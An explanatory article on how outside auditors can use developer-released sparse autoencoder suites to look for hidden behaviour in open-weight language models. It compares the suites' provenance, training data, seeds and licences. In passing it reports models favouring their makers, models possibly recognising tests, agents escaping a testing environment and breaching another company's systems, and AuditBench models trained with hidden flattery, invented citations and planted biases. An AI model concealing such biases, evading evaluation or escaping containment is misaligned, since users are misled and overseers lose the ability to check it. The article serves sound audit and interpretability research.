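# Relying on Developer-Released Sparse Autoencoder Suites in Independent AI Audits

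## Sparse autoencoders and what an outside auditor does with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. People can label some of those parts, so researchers use SAEs to look for things inside a model that its answers may not show. Training good SAEs takes a lot of computing power. Some language model developers now publish collections of SAEs for their own models, which outside auditors can use for free.

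Suppose an auditor downloads an open-weight assistant, a chat model whose developer has published the trained network for anyone to run. The auditor wants to know whether the assistant secretly favours its developer's products, for example by leaning towards the developer's phone when a user asks for help choosing between three.

The suspicion is reasonable. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and had other models grade how favourably each answer treated the company concerned. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably than its rivals, while the study found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effects were small, at 0.148 for xAI and 0.036 for OpenAI on a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, and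 a user would not notice them in ordinary conversation. The study concerned companies' reputations, which is related to shopping advice but not the same.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models associate their own companies and chief executives with the idea of "good" more strongly than they do others. When the researchers told models that they were a fictional assistant called Kingo, the models favoured Kingo's fictional maker. An auditor who runs a downloaded assistant without its usual identity instructions could therefore miss a preference that customers encounter in normal use.

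Behavioural tests also don't establish why a model is partial. Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes: the developer intended the partiality, it was a side effect of training data or written guidelines, or the model developed it on its own. They also found that, at the four companies whose models were partial, the newest models were the least so. This could mean that the models have really improved or that newer ones are better at detecting tests. For both reasons, an auditor may want to examine a model's internals.

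### Why single neurons are hard to read

The auditor downloads a language model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers fixed by training. When the model processes a text, it uses these weights to compute temporary numbers called activations.

The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model carries a list of numbers, often several thousand long, through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the shared channel through which all these components communicate. Whatever makes the assistant favour its maker's phone must pass through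 this channel to affect the answer.

Reading the channel one number at a time, by checking which texts make that number large, mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves "neuron" for numbers inside the MLP, while other authors use it for any entry in a list of activations. In the residual stream, there is also no operation that treats individual entries as special, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space of activations, spread over many entries.

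The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that when concepts occur rarely, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This has not been proven to happen in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that methods like SAEs can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

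SAEs rely on the observation that a model may be able to represent millions of concepts but needs only a few for any one token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses relativity and eggs as an example. Relativity is relevant to a question about Einstein and eggs to a text about omelettes, but the two seldom come up together.

### The equations, with a small example

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

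$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The vector $x$ has $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ has $M$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each column of the matrix $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space. A feature is one of these directions together with a number for how strongly it is active, and the SAE's dictionary is the full set of directions. The function $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. The JumpReLU version leaves a feature's raw score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise replaces it with zero.

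Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise a loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero feature. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 norm) instead, because a count provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. JumpReLU training uses approximate gradients to solve this problem. But the L1 penalty can be lowered without switching off any features, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1.

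In this toy example, the activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features. Let $x = (1.3, 2.2, 0.7)$, with every threshold at 0.5 and the decoder's bias at zero. The labels and raw scores are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The maker's products | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2. Buying advice | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
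| 3. Cooking | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4. Legal text | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |

The decoder adds twice the first direction to once the second and gets $\hat{x} = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$. The squared error is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and two active features, the loss is 0.02 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.04. The middle entry of the activation is 2.2, of which 1.6 comes from the feature for the maker's products and 0.6 from the feature for buying advice. Someone reading that neuron alone would see only the total and couldn't recover the two parts.

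The auditor can also test whether feature 1 affects the recommendation by subtracting its contribution, (1.2, 1.6, 0), from the real activation, running the rest of the model from the result, (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), and comparing the answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is better to edit the real activation than to replace it with an edited reconstruction. Replacing it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the auditor could mistake the resulting damage for the effect of the feature.

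Some published collections also include transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, whereas SAEs are trained to reconstruct their own input.

### The usual quality figures

Three numbers come up whenever someone describes an SAE.

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. In the toy case it is 2. McDougall and colleagues trained most of their SAEs towards L0 targets between 10 and 150. A low L0 gives the auditor fewer features to read on each token, but the reconstruction is usually worse.

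Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. To compute it, one divides the SAE's average squared error by the error one would make by guessing the average activation every time. If the average activation in the toy case were (0.3, 1.2, 0.7), that guess would miss $x$ by a squared error of 2, so the SAE's 0.02 would leave 1 per cent unexplained. (The real figure takes both averages over many tokens.)

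Added loss is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.4 with the reconstruction, its prediction loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, rises from about 0.693 to 0.916, so the added loss is about 0.22.

SAEs with similar unexplained variance can differ in added loss, because unexplained variance depends only on the size of the errors, while added loss depends on whether the model was using the information that was lost. In the Gemma Scope 2 evaluations, SAEs on the residual stream had consistently higher added loss than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although unexplained variance was roughly the same. Both figures are also averages over a large body of text. A preference that matters only when someone wants to buy a phone would barely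 affect either, so good scores are weak evidence that the dictionary has captured it. McDougall and colleagues themselves write that the field has no agreed measure of whether an SAE is good.

Researchers compare two features using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Features 1 and 2 in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.48, and features 1 and 4 have 0. Researchers can use this measure to check whether two dictionaries for the same place in the same model contain the same feature.

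### Where the labels come from

Nobody chooses in advance which concepts an SAE should find, so the features come out of training without names. Someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. Google DeepMind shows one feature that is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and describes it in the caption as "apparently related to idioms".

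Because there are thousands or millions of features, another language model has to label them. In McDougall and colleagues' procedure, the labelling model receives some passages that activate the feature and some that do not, and writes a short explanation as the label. To score the label, a model gets it along with a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The label's score is high if the model picks well. Labels for features that are active less often tended to score somewhat better.

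A misleading label can still score highly. Suppose the toy dictionary's first feature is active on praise of the maker's products, but its label mentions only the products. If the shuffled list contains praise of the maker's phone alongside passages about football and tax law, the label will pass easily. It would fail against neutral or hostile passages about the same phone, which are the ones that matter to an auditor checking for favouritism. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weakly supported, and ask for near misses and counterexamples before calling the support strong.

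### What the auditor needs from the developer

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines an audit as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. In a third-party audit, someone outside the organisation does the assessing, to avoid the incentives that come with self-reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes self-reporting as companies "grading their own homework".

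Auditors can do much of their work without access to a model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that this access lets an auditor test a system end to end without specialist knowledge of how it works. The auditor in the phone example would also start with this kind of access. But an SAE takes activations as input, and computing them requires the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list this kind of analysis among the techniques that black-box access rules out.

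An auditor of a closed model therefore needs the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues describe ways to grant access safely, such as an interface that runs the auditor's code without releasing the weights, or a secure room on the developer's premises. In practice, developers may allow much less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the response after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

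How much internal access helps depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to do three kinds of audit, varying their access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than access did in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to a hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four open-weight language models, though access to further layers added little. Measuring the size of the assistant's favouritism looks more like estimating the classifier's difference in treatment, while finding out what is behind the favouritism looks more like detecting lies.

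An auditor can compute an open-weight model's activations without anyone's permission. The download does not normally include the training data or the developer's internal records, but it is enough to run an SAE. The auditor still needs the SAE itself, and training a full set costs far more than most outside groups can easily spend. A released suite removes that obstacle. Google DeepMind's first suite contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, and a suite that comes with labels and browsing pages lets an auditor search for the developer's name on the first day. Developers also have auditing in mind. McDougall and colleagues list checking whether a model is pursuing hidden goals among the problems their suite might help with.

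The developer makes both the weights and the dictionary, but the weights are what the auditor is examining, and changing them to hide a preference also changes the product. The dictionary is a separate file, so a gap or misleading label in it, deliberate or accidental, leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. If the auditor searches the suite for a feature that favours the developer and finds none, the assistant may be impartial, or the dictionary may lack the feature. The auditor has to decide whether a tool made by the audited party can serve as evidence about that party, and if so, evidence of what.

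## Who made the released suites and what they disclose

Google and Alibaba have each published SAE suites for their own open-weight models, while the suites described here for Meta's Llama models come from outside Meta. An auditor who uses a ready-made dictionary to examine Gemma or Qwen is therefore relying on the audited party, unlike one who does the same for Llama. The names Gemma Scope, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope are so similar that this difference is easy to miss.

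### Suites from the developers

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, which have about 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The suite covers every layer of the two smaller models but only three layers of the largest. Each layer of the smaller models has separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Google DeepMind trained several versions of each SAE with different L0 values, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 to about a million features.

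Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google offers each of the five sizes as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as a chat model (also called an instruction-tuned or instruct model), which has had further training in answering users. McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 260,000 features at every layer of all ten models, and a wider choice of sizes at four layers of each model. They also include dictionaries that span several layers, for tracing a computation through the network.

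Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Each group has one SAE for every layer of one model, for a total of 544 SAEs. The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. The SAEs have between 32,000 and 128,000 features each. They cover only the residual stream, so an auditor who wants to know whether an attention block or an MLP added something to it needs another tool.

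Alibaba promotes the suite mainly to people who build models. Alibaba Cloud says it can be used to steer a model's answers, sort data, improve training and choose benchmarks. The Qwen team has used the features in training experiments. Deng and colleagues mention auditing as future work, suggesting that features might give signs of deception or hidden objectives that are hard to detect from a model's outputs.

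### Suites from outsiders

Llama Scope was made by He, Shu and colleagues (2024), not by Meta. *Llama Scope* lists their affiliations as Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They trained SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and about 8 billion weights. Each layer has dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, all in two sizes, for a total of 256 dictionaries. The group also published its code for training SAEs and for interpreting and displaying the features.

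A Shanghai group built Llama Scope, so an auditor of Llama 3.1 can use it without worrying that Meta shaped the dictionary to its own advantage. The auditor still has to trust the group's competence, but the public code makes that easier to check.

He et al. compare their suite with SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI trained for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Some of those SAEs are far larger, with up to 34 million features. But both companies keep the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 private, so an outside auditor could not run the SAEs.

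Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has published two SAEs for Llama models. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), one reads layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter model and the other reads layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model. The second SAE lets an auditor examine a much larger model than the other suites do, but only at one layer. For example, it can't show a preference for the maker's phone if the model computes that preference after layer 50.

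Neither this announcement nor Goodfire's earlier post on Llama 3 mentions Meta as a partner or funder. Anthropic, which competes with Meta, invested in Goodfire's April 2025 funding round. That investment gives Goodfire no obvious reason to present Llama favorably, but it would matter much more in an audit of Claude. Goodfire also had its own commercial interest, because the two SAEs powered Ember, its interface for reading and steering models.

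In September 2024, Goodfire opened an online preview in which people could chat with Llama 3 8B and adjust its features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the company first filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" and invited safety researchers to request access to them. The filtering was understandable, but it matters for audits because someone who searched the preview for a harmful feature and found nothing could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn it or Goodfire had removed it. The post is about the preview, and Goodfire does not mention any such filter in its announcement of the two later SAEs.

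### The suites compared

In this table, "not given" means that the maker's main account of how it trained the SAEs leaves the item out.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Llama Scope | Goodfire's SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Google DeepMind | McDougall and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | He and colleagues | Goodfire |
| Maker's tie to the developer | Same company | Same company | Same company | None stated | None stated |
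| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Layers | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | All | All | All | One per model |
| Features per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 | 32,000 or 128,000 | Not given |
| Base or chat | Base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | Both | Base, except for one 27B chat model | Base | Chat |
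| Training text | Same kind as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Same kind as Gemma 3's pretraining text; public prompts for chat | In-house pretraining text | SlimPajama, a public collection | Builds on earlier work with public chat data |
| Training code | Google's own codebase | Google's own codebase | Not given | Public | Not given |
| Seeds | One for the whole suite, disclosed privately | Extra seeds for one setting at four layers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
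| Quality figures | L0, unexplained variance, added loss | L0, unexplained variance, added loss, label scores | L0 only | L0, explained variance, added loss | L0 only |
| Terms of use | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own licence, plus a caution | Public download | "Open-source", licence not given |

### What text the SAEs learned from

An SAE can only learn features that are active on the text its makers feed through the model. If that text rarely mentions phones, the SAE may have no good feature for recommending one, even if the model has a strong preference. So the auditor would like to know what the text contained.

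Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope autoencoders on text sampled from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and kept each kind of text in its original proportion. An auditor can search the collection and count, for example, the reviews of a particular phone.

Google and Alibaba used private text. Google trained Gemma Scope 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, the large body of writing the base model first learned from. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on text from this distribution too. Both choices are reasonable because pretraining text covers what the model had a chance to learn. But the published scores measure how well the SAEs handle the sort of text they were trained on. They give the auditor less information about shopping conversations, and nobody outside Google can inspect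 the training text to see how different it is from those conversations.

The SAEs in the first Gemma Scope are for Gemma 2, but Google trained them on the kind of text it had used for Gemma 1. Google DeepMind also tested them on parts of the Pile, a public text collection. They did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. The team guesses that they did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English. An auditor who tests a Gemma 2 assistant in German can expect poorer reconstructions than the headline figures indicate.

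Alibaba Cloud reports training Qwen-Scope on half a billion tokens sampled from the pretraining data of the models concerned. Google trained each SAE in the first Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens, 8 to 32 times as many. Rare concepts will have appeared less often in the smaller sample, and an SAE needs examples of a concept to form a feature for it. But the suites also differ in their models, dictionary sizes and training methods, so the token counts alone don't show that Qwen-Scope is worse.

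### Base models and chat models

The preference in the phone example could come from pretraining text that praises the developer's products, or from later training in which the developer taught the model how to answer customers. If it comes from the later training, a dictionary built for the base model may not have a feature for it.

The first Gemma Scope contains SAEs for one chat model, Gemma 2 9B, at three layers. Google made the training data by taking its usual pretraining documents and adding the markers that surround a user's turn and a model's reply. So Google trained these SAEs on the chat model's activations, but not on conversations.

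Google DeepMind compared the SAEs trained on the chat model with those trained on the base model, using 1,024 answers written by the chat model. Both kinds of SAE added almost the same loss when their reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations, but the base SAEs left more of the variance unexplained. The team speculates that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If that is right, a small added loss does not show that the base SAEs have the features that chat training added.

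The Gemma Scope 2 team made a chat-model counterpart for every base-model SAE by training the base SAE further on conversations. The users' messages come from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. An auditor can search the public messages for shopping questions and generate similar replies with the same model. Starting from the base SAE makes it easy to compare the two versions, but it may favour features that the base model already had. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier work at Google DeepMind in which most features did not need replacing when the team moved from a base model to a chat model.

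Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is an instruct model, but its SAEs were also trained on pretraining text. In the model cards, Qwen tells users that base-model SAEs are also reasonable for exploring later versions of a model in most situations. But the card for Qwen3-30B-A3B has no measurements to support this, and its worked example runs the base model. An auditor would have to test that advice on the assistant being audited.

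Goodfire, by contrast, found that training SAEs for a non-chat model or on ordinary web text produced interesting features, but that they "didn't transfer as well to chat applications". It conjectures that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which ordinary text lacks. It therefore trained its Llama 3 SAE on the chat model's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

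This does not contradict Google's result, because Google measured the average effect on next-token prediction, while Goodfire wanted features it could use to change how a chatbot behaves. Goodfire's goal is closer to the auditor's, but it judged partly by impression and published fewer numbers.

### One seed for a whole suite

Training an SAE starts from random directions, which are determined by the seed. In its 2024 report, Google DeepMind explains how it drew these directions and gives the learning rate, the batch size and many other settings, but it does not mention the seed in its account of training. The omission later mattered to researchers who had built on the suite.

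Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used Gemma Scope to study whether the same features recur from one layer of Gemma 2 to the next. The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 at one layer might correspond to feature 9,000 at the next. The researchers paired each feature at layer $A$ with exactly one at layer $B$, choosing the pairing $P$ that makes the total squared difference between the paired directions as small as possible:

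$$\min_P \sum_i \lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{P(i)}^{(B)} \rVert^2$$

Here $d_i^{(A)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $A$. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and feature thresholds grow with them, so the researchers first multiplied each direction by its feature's threshold. They also used encoder directions in the matching, though decoder directions alone worked about as well.

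To check whether the pairs made sense, Balagansky and colleagues gave the labels of paired features to another language model, which classified their meanings as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment involved about 1,600 classifications, on 100 chains of features running through 16 layers. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but the number rose after the tenth layer, and the researchers concluded that features persist over several layers.

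In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI report that an SAE's features depend strongly on its seed. They learned only through private communication with DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They conclude that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues are "likely dependent on this hyperparameter choice".

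If two dictionaries have the same size and seed, feature 500 starts in the same direction in both. The residual streams at neighbouring layers are also similar, because each layer only adds to the running total. Training may therefore move feature 500 to similar directions in both dictionaries. Features paired across the two dictionaries would then match better than if each SAE had started from its own random directions, and the match would partly reflect how Google trained the suite.

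The size of this effect is unclear. Balagansky and colleagues also paired features by number, without any matching, and found large differences. So the shared seed had not simply kept the features in the same order, though it could still have made good matches easier to find. Finding out would require repeating the experiment on SAEs with different seeds, which Paulo and Belrose do not report doing.

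An auditor could make the same mistake with more serious consequences. Suppose the auditor finds a feature for praise of the maker's products at layers 19, 20 and 21 of a Gemma 2 model. These findings count for less than three independent ones because the three SAEs share a seed, a kind of training text and a maker. Finding no such feature at any of the three layers would also count for less, since the shared seed might have caused all three SAEs to miss it.

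For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues include SAEs trained with additional seeds, for one combination of dictionary size and L0 at four layers of each model. An auditor can use these to see how much a finding depends on the seed. Many other dictionaries in the suite share an origin, because the chat SAEs and the multi-layer dictionaries start from SAEs that the team had already trained. In one example that the team tracked, the features stayed fairly similar to their starting directions throughout training. The team discloses all this, so an auditor can at least avoid treating agreement between these dictionaries as independent confirmation.

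### Quality figures that are hard to compare

Google DeepMind published unexplained variance and added loss for the first Gemma Scope, and He and colleagues published similar measures for Llama Scope. The two teams define the variance measure differently, so an auditor can't directly compare the variance figures to see which suite is more accurate.

Google divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of guessing the average activation, while *Llama Scope* divides it by the squared length of the activation itself. The toy SAE from the previous section left 1 per cent unexplained under Google's formula. Its squared error was 0.02 and the activation, (1.3, 2.2, 0.7), has a squared length of 7.02, so it leaves about 0.3 per cent unexplained under the *Llama Scope* formula, which makes the same SAE look more than three times as accurate.

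Google also calculated its figures from less text, using about 2 million tokens (2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each), while He and colleagues used 50 million. Either amount is probably enough for a stable average, though rare features may hardly appear in 2 million tokens.

For Qwen-Scope, Deng and colleagues report neither unexplained variance nor added loss in their account of training. They do report that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, meaning features that never become active, but an SAE can have no dead features and still reconstruct activations badly. They also left activations of extreme size out of the training data, mostly from the first token of a text in the two smaller Qwen3 models, so an auditor should not expect the SAEs to work well on such activations.

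Goodfire tested its SAEs on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics" but published only the L0 values, 91 for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. It also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade, from 0 to 10, how well the features could steer a model, for instance into talking like a pirate. The announcement does not include the grades.

Even careful documentation contains small mistakes. In the model card for the SAEs of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, McDougall and colleagues describe one folder as containing SAEs for the 270-million-parameter base model, which looks like text left over from another card. The card also gives the range for a "large" L0 as 60 to 150, whereas the suite's announcement gives 90 to 150. Each SAE's settings file lists its exact L0, and auditors should use that value.

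The feature labels often come from a different company than the SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts labels for Gemma Scope, and Balagansky and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the ones they used. Goodfire used Anthropic's Claude to label its Llama 3 SAE's features. An auditor who searches such a suite by keyword is therefore relying on at least two companies, and either company's work could cause a search to fail.

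### Licences and the Qwen-Scope caution

Google released both Gemma Scope suites under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the files, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Google cannot revoke the licence for users who follow its terms. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence with its own conditions, so an auditor needs to read both.

Qwen-Scope comes with more restrictions. On the model card, Qwen lists the licence as "other" and links to a separate file. A section of the card headed "Caution", which also appears at the end of the Qwen team's report, prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to generate or spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory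 and inflammatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear the legal liability. Under the last sentence, the "right of final interpretation of this statement belongs to the project owner".

Reading features seems safe under this text, but other ordinary audit steps are less clearly safe. To test whether a feature causes favouritism, the auditor subtracts it and compares the answers, which someone could describe as interfering with the model's capabilities. The auditor might reply that this is scientific research, but that reply is weaker if a paying customer or a regulator commissioned the work. An auditor checking whether the model discriminates may need to steer it into producing discriminatory text, and may want to print examples in the report. An audit of political censorship could conflict with the clause on socialist core values.

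The last sentence of the caution causes the most difficulty because the project owner is part of Alibaba, the company under audit. Alibaba could decide after reading an unfavourable report that the auditor had broken the rules. The auditor's copy of the files would still work, but the threat of a legal dispute might discourage a small organisation from publishing.

The caution may not have this force. A court might not treat a paragraph on a model card as part of the licence, or might read it narrowly as a ban on abuse. The Qwen team recommends the suite for auditing research, which suggests that it did not write the caution with auditors in mind. An auditor who plans to steer a Qwen model and publish the results would still be wise to ask Alibaba for written permission first. The drawback is that the auditor would then be telling the audited party about the audit and what it will involve.

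### Upkeep and newer models

People find errors in released SAEs, and the software around them changes, so it matters to auditors whether the developers still maintain their suites.

Google DeepMind's team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hopes the suite will be useful to others. The suite is large for a team that had moved its main effort elsewhere, and its model card names a contact person. But an auditor should not count on Google to release a third version or to investigate a subtle fault in the second.

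Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice on its earlier post that it had deprecated its SAE demo and the API that let other programs use the features. In its 2025 announcement, the company had pointed researchers to example notebooks that used this API. An auditor who has downloaded the SAE files can still run them without Goodfire, but one who relied on the API may no longer be able to repeat an earlier result. It is therefore sensible to keep a copy of the exact files behind any published finding.

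Outside groups help maintain the suites. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets people browse features from Alibaba's suite, although the site had not enabled the tool that shows which features respond to new text. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page shows that SAELens, a free software library for working with SAEs, can load the suite's SAEs for the 27-billion-weight model. These services make a suite easier to use, but they distribute the developer's dictionaries without independently checking them.

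The lack of suites for new models is a bigger problem than old software. Each SAE is made for one place in one model, and developers replace their models much faster than they publish suites. None of the five suites in the table covers a generation later than Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3. Goodfire's SAE for a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B is the only one for a model with more than 35 billion weights. An auditor of a newer or larger open-weight model may have no general-purpose suite to use, from the developer or anyone else.

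Volunteers sometimes fill part of the gap. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* offers SAEs for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. Despite the name, Alibaba did not release it. Its maker built the suite to help train a small model that speeds up the large one. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, less than a quarter of what Alibaba used for Qwen-Scope. The maker also notes that an earlier version, trained on only 50 million tokens, reconstructs the model's written-out reasoning better than the final version does. The suite might be useful for auditing the model as a programming assistant, but SAEs trained only on code are unlikely to contain the features that matter to the auditor with the phone question.

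## What an audit can conclude from a borrowed dictionary

Once the auditor has the assistant and a matching suite on the same computer, they can begin the seven-step search for favouritism. They depend on the suite's maker for most of the middle steps, but not for the first or last.

| Step | In the phone audit | What comes from the suite's maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose prompts | Write requests for help choosing a phone | Nothing |
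| 2. Record activations | Run the assistant and save the residual stream at one layer | The choice of layers |
| 3. Encode them | Turn each activation into feature strengths | The dictionary |
| 4. Rank the features | Keep the strongest or most unusual ones | Sometimes, figures on how common each feature is |
| 5. Read the labels | Look for the developer's name, praise or advertising | The labels, unless a third party wrote them |
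| 6. Form a hypothesis | Guess that the assistant praises its developer's phone more than rival phones | Nothing directly, but the labels suggest the guess |
| 7. Test it on the model | Swap the brands, suppress the feature and compare the answers | Nothing |

An auditor who relies on borrowed SAEs can examine only the models and layers their makers chose to cover. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, analyzed Llama 3.3 70B at layer 50 because no other layer had a public SAE. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a biosecurity audit from a hackathon, used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 but needed a custom SAE for Gemma 4 because Google had not released one.

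The third step requires the most trust. The encoder gives strengths only for features in the dictionary, so if the dictionary has no feature for favouring the developer, its output may look the same as it would for an impartial assistant. The reconstruction error measures how much the SAE missed but doesn't identify what it missed.

Ranking is necessary because there is so much output. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has about 121 features active on each token, so 50 prompts of 30 tokens each would produce about 180,000 feature strengths. Sorting by strength alone can fill the top of the list with features that are active on nearly everything. Cywiński and colleagues used a score that favours rarer features:

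$$\text{score}(i) = \bar{f}_i \cdot \log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on the tokens of interest, and $p_i$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. Suppose a feature for polite phrasing has an average strength of 4 and is active on one token in 10, while a feature for phone advertising has an average strength of 2 and is active on one token in 10,000. The politeness feature scores 4 × ln(10) ≈ 9.2 and the advertising feature scores 2 × ln(10,000) ≈ 18.4, so the advertising feature ranks higher. The researchers took $p_i$ from Neuronpedia for Gemma Scope and measured it on 2 million tokens of web text for Goodfire's SAE. An auditor who doubts the published figures can also measure it this way.

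An audit can also miss a feature because of how it handles labels. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran tests on small Gemma models. They used the first Neuronpedia label when a feature had several, and left unlabelled features out of their scores. This is a sensible way to process a long list, but an unlabelled feature for favouritism would drop out without anyone looking at it.

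### AuditBench

To measure how well this procedure works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for *AuditBench* by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The behaviour closest to the phone example is a subtle bias towards self-promotion.

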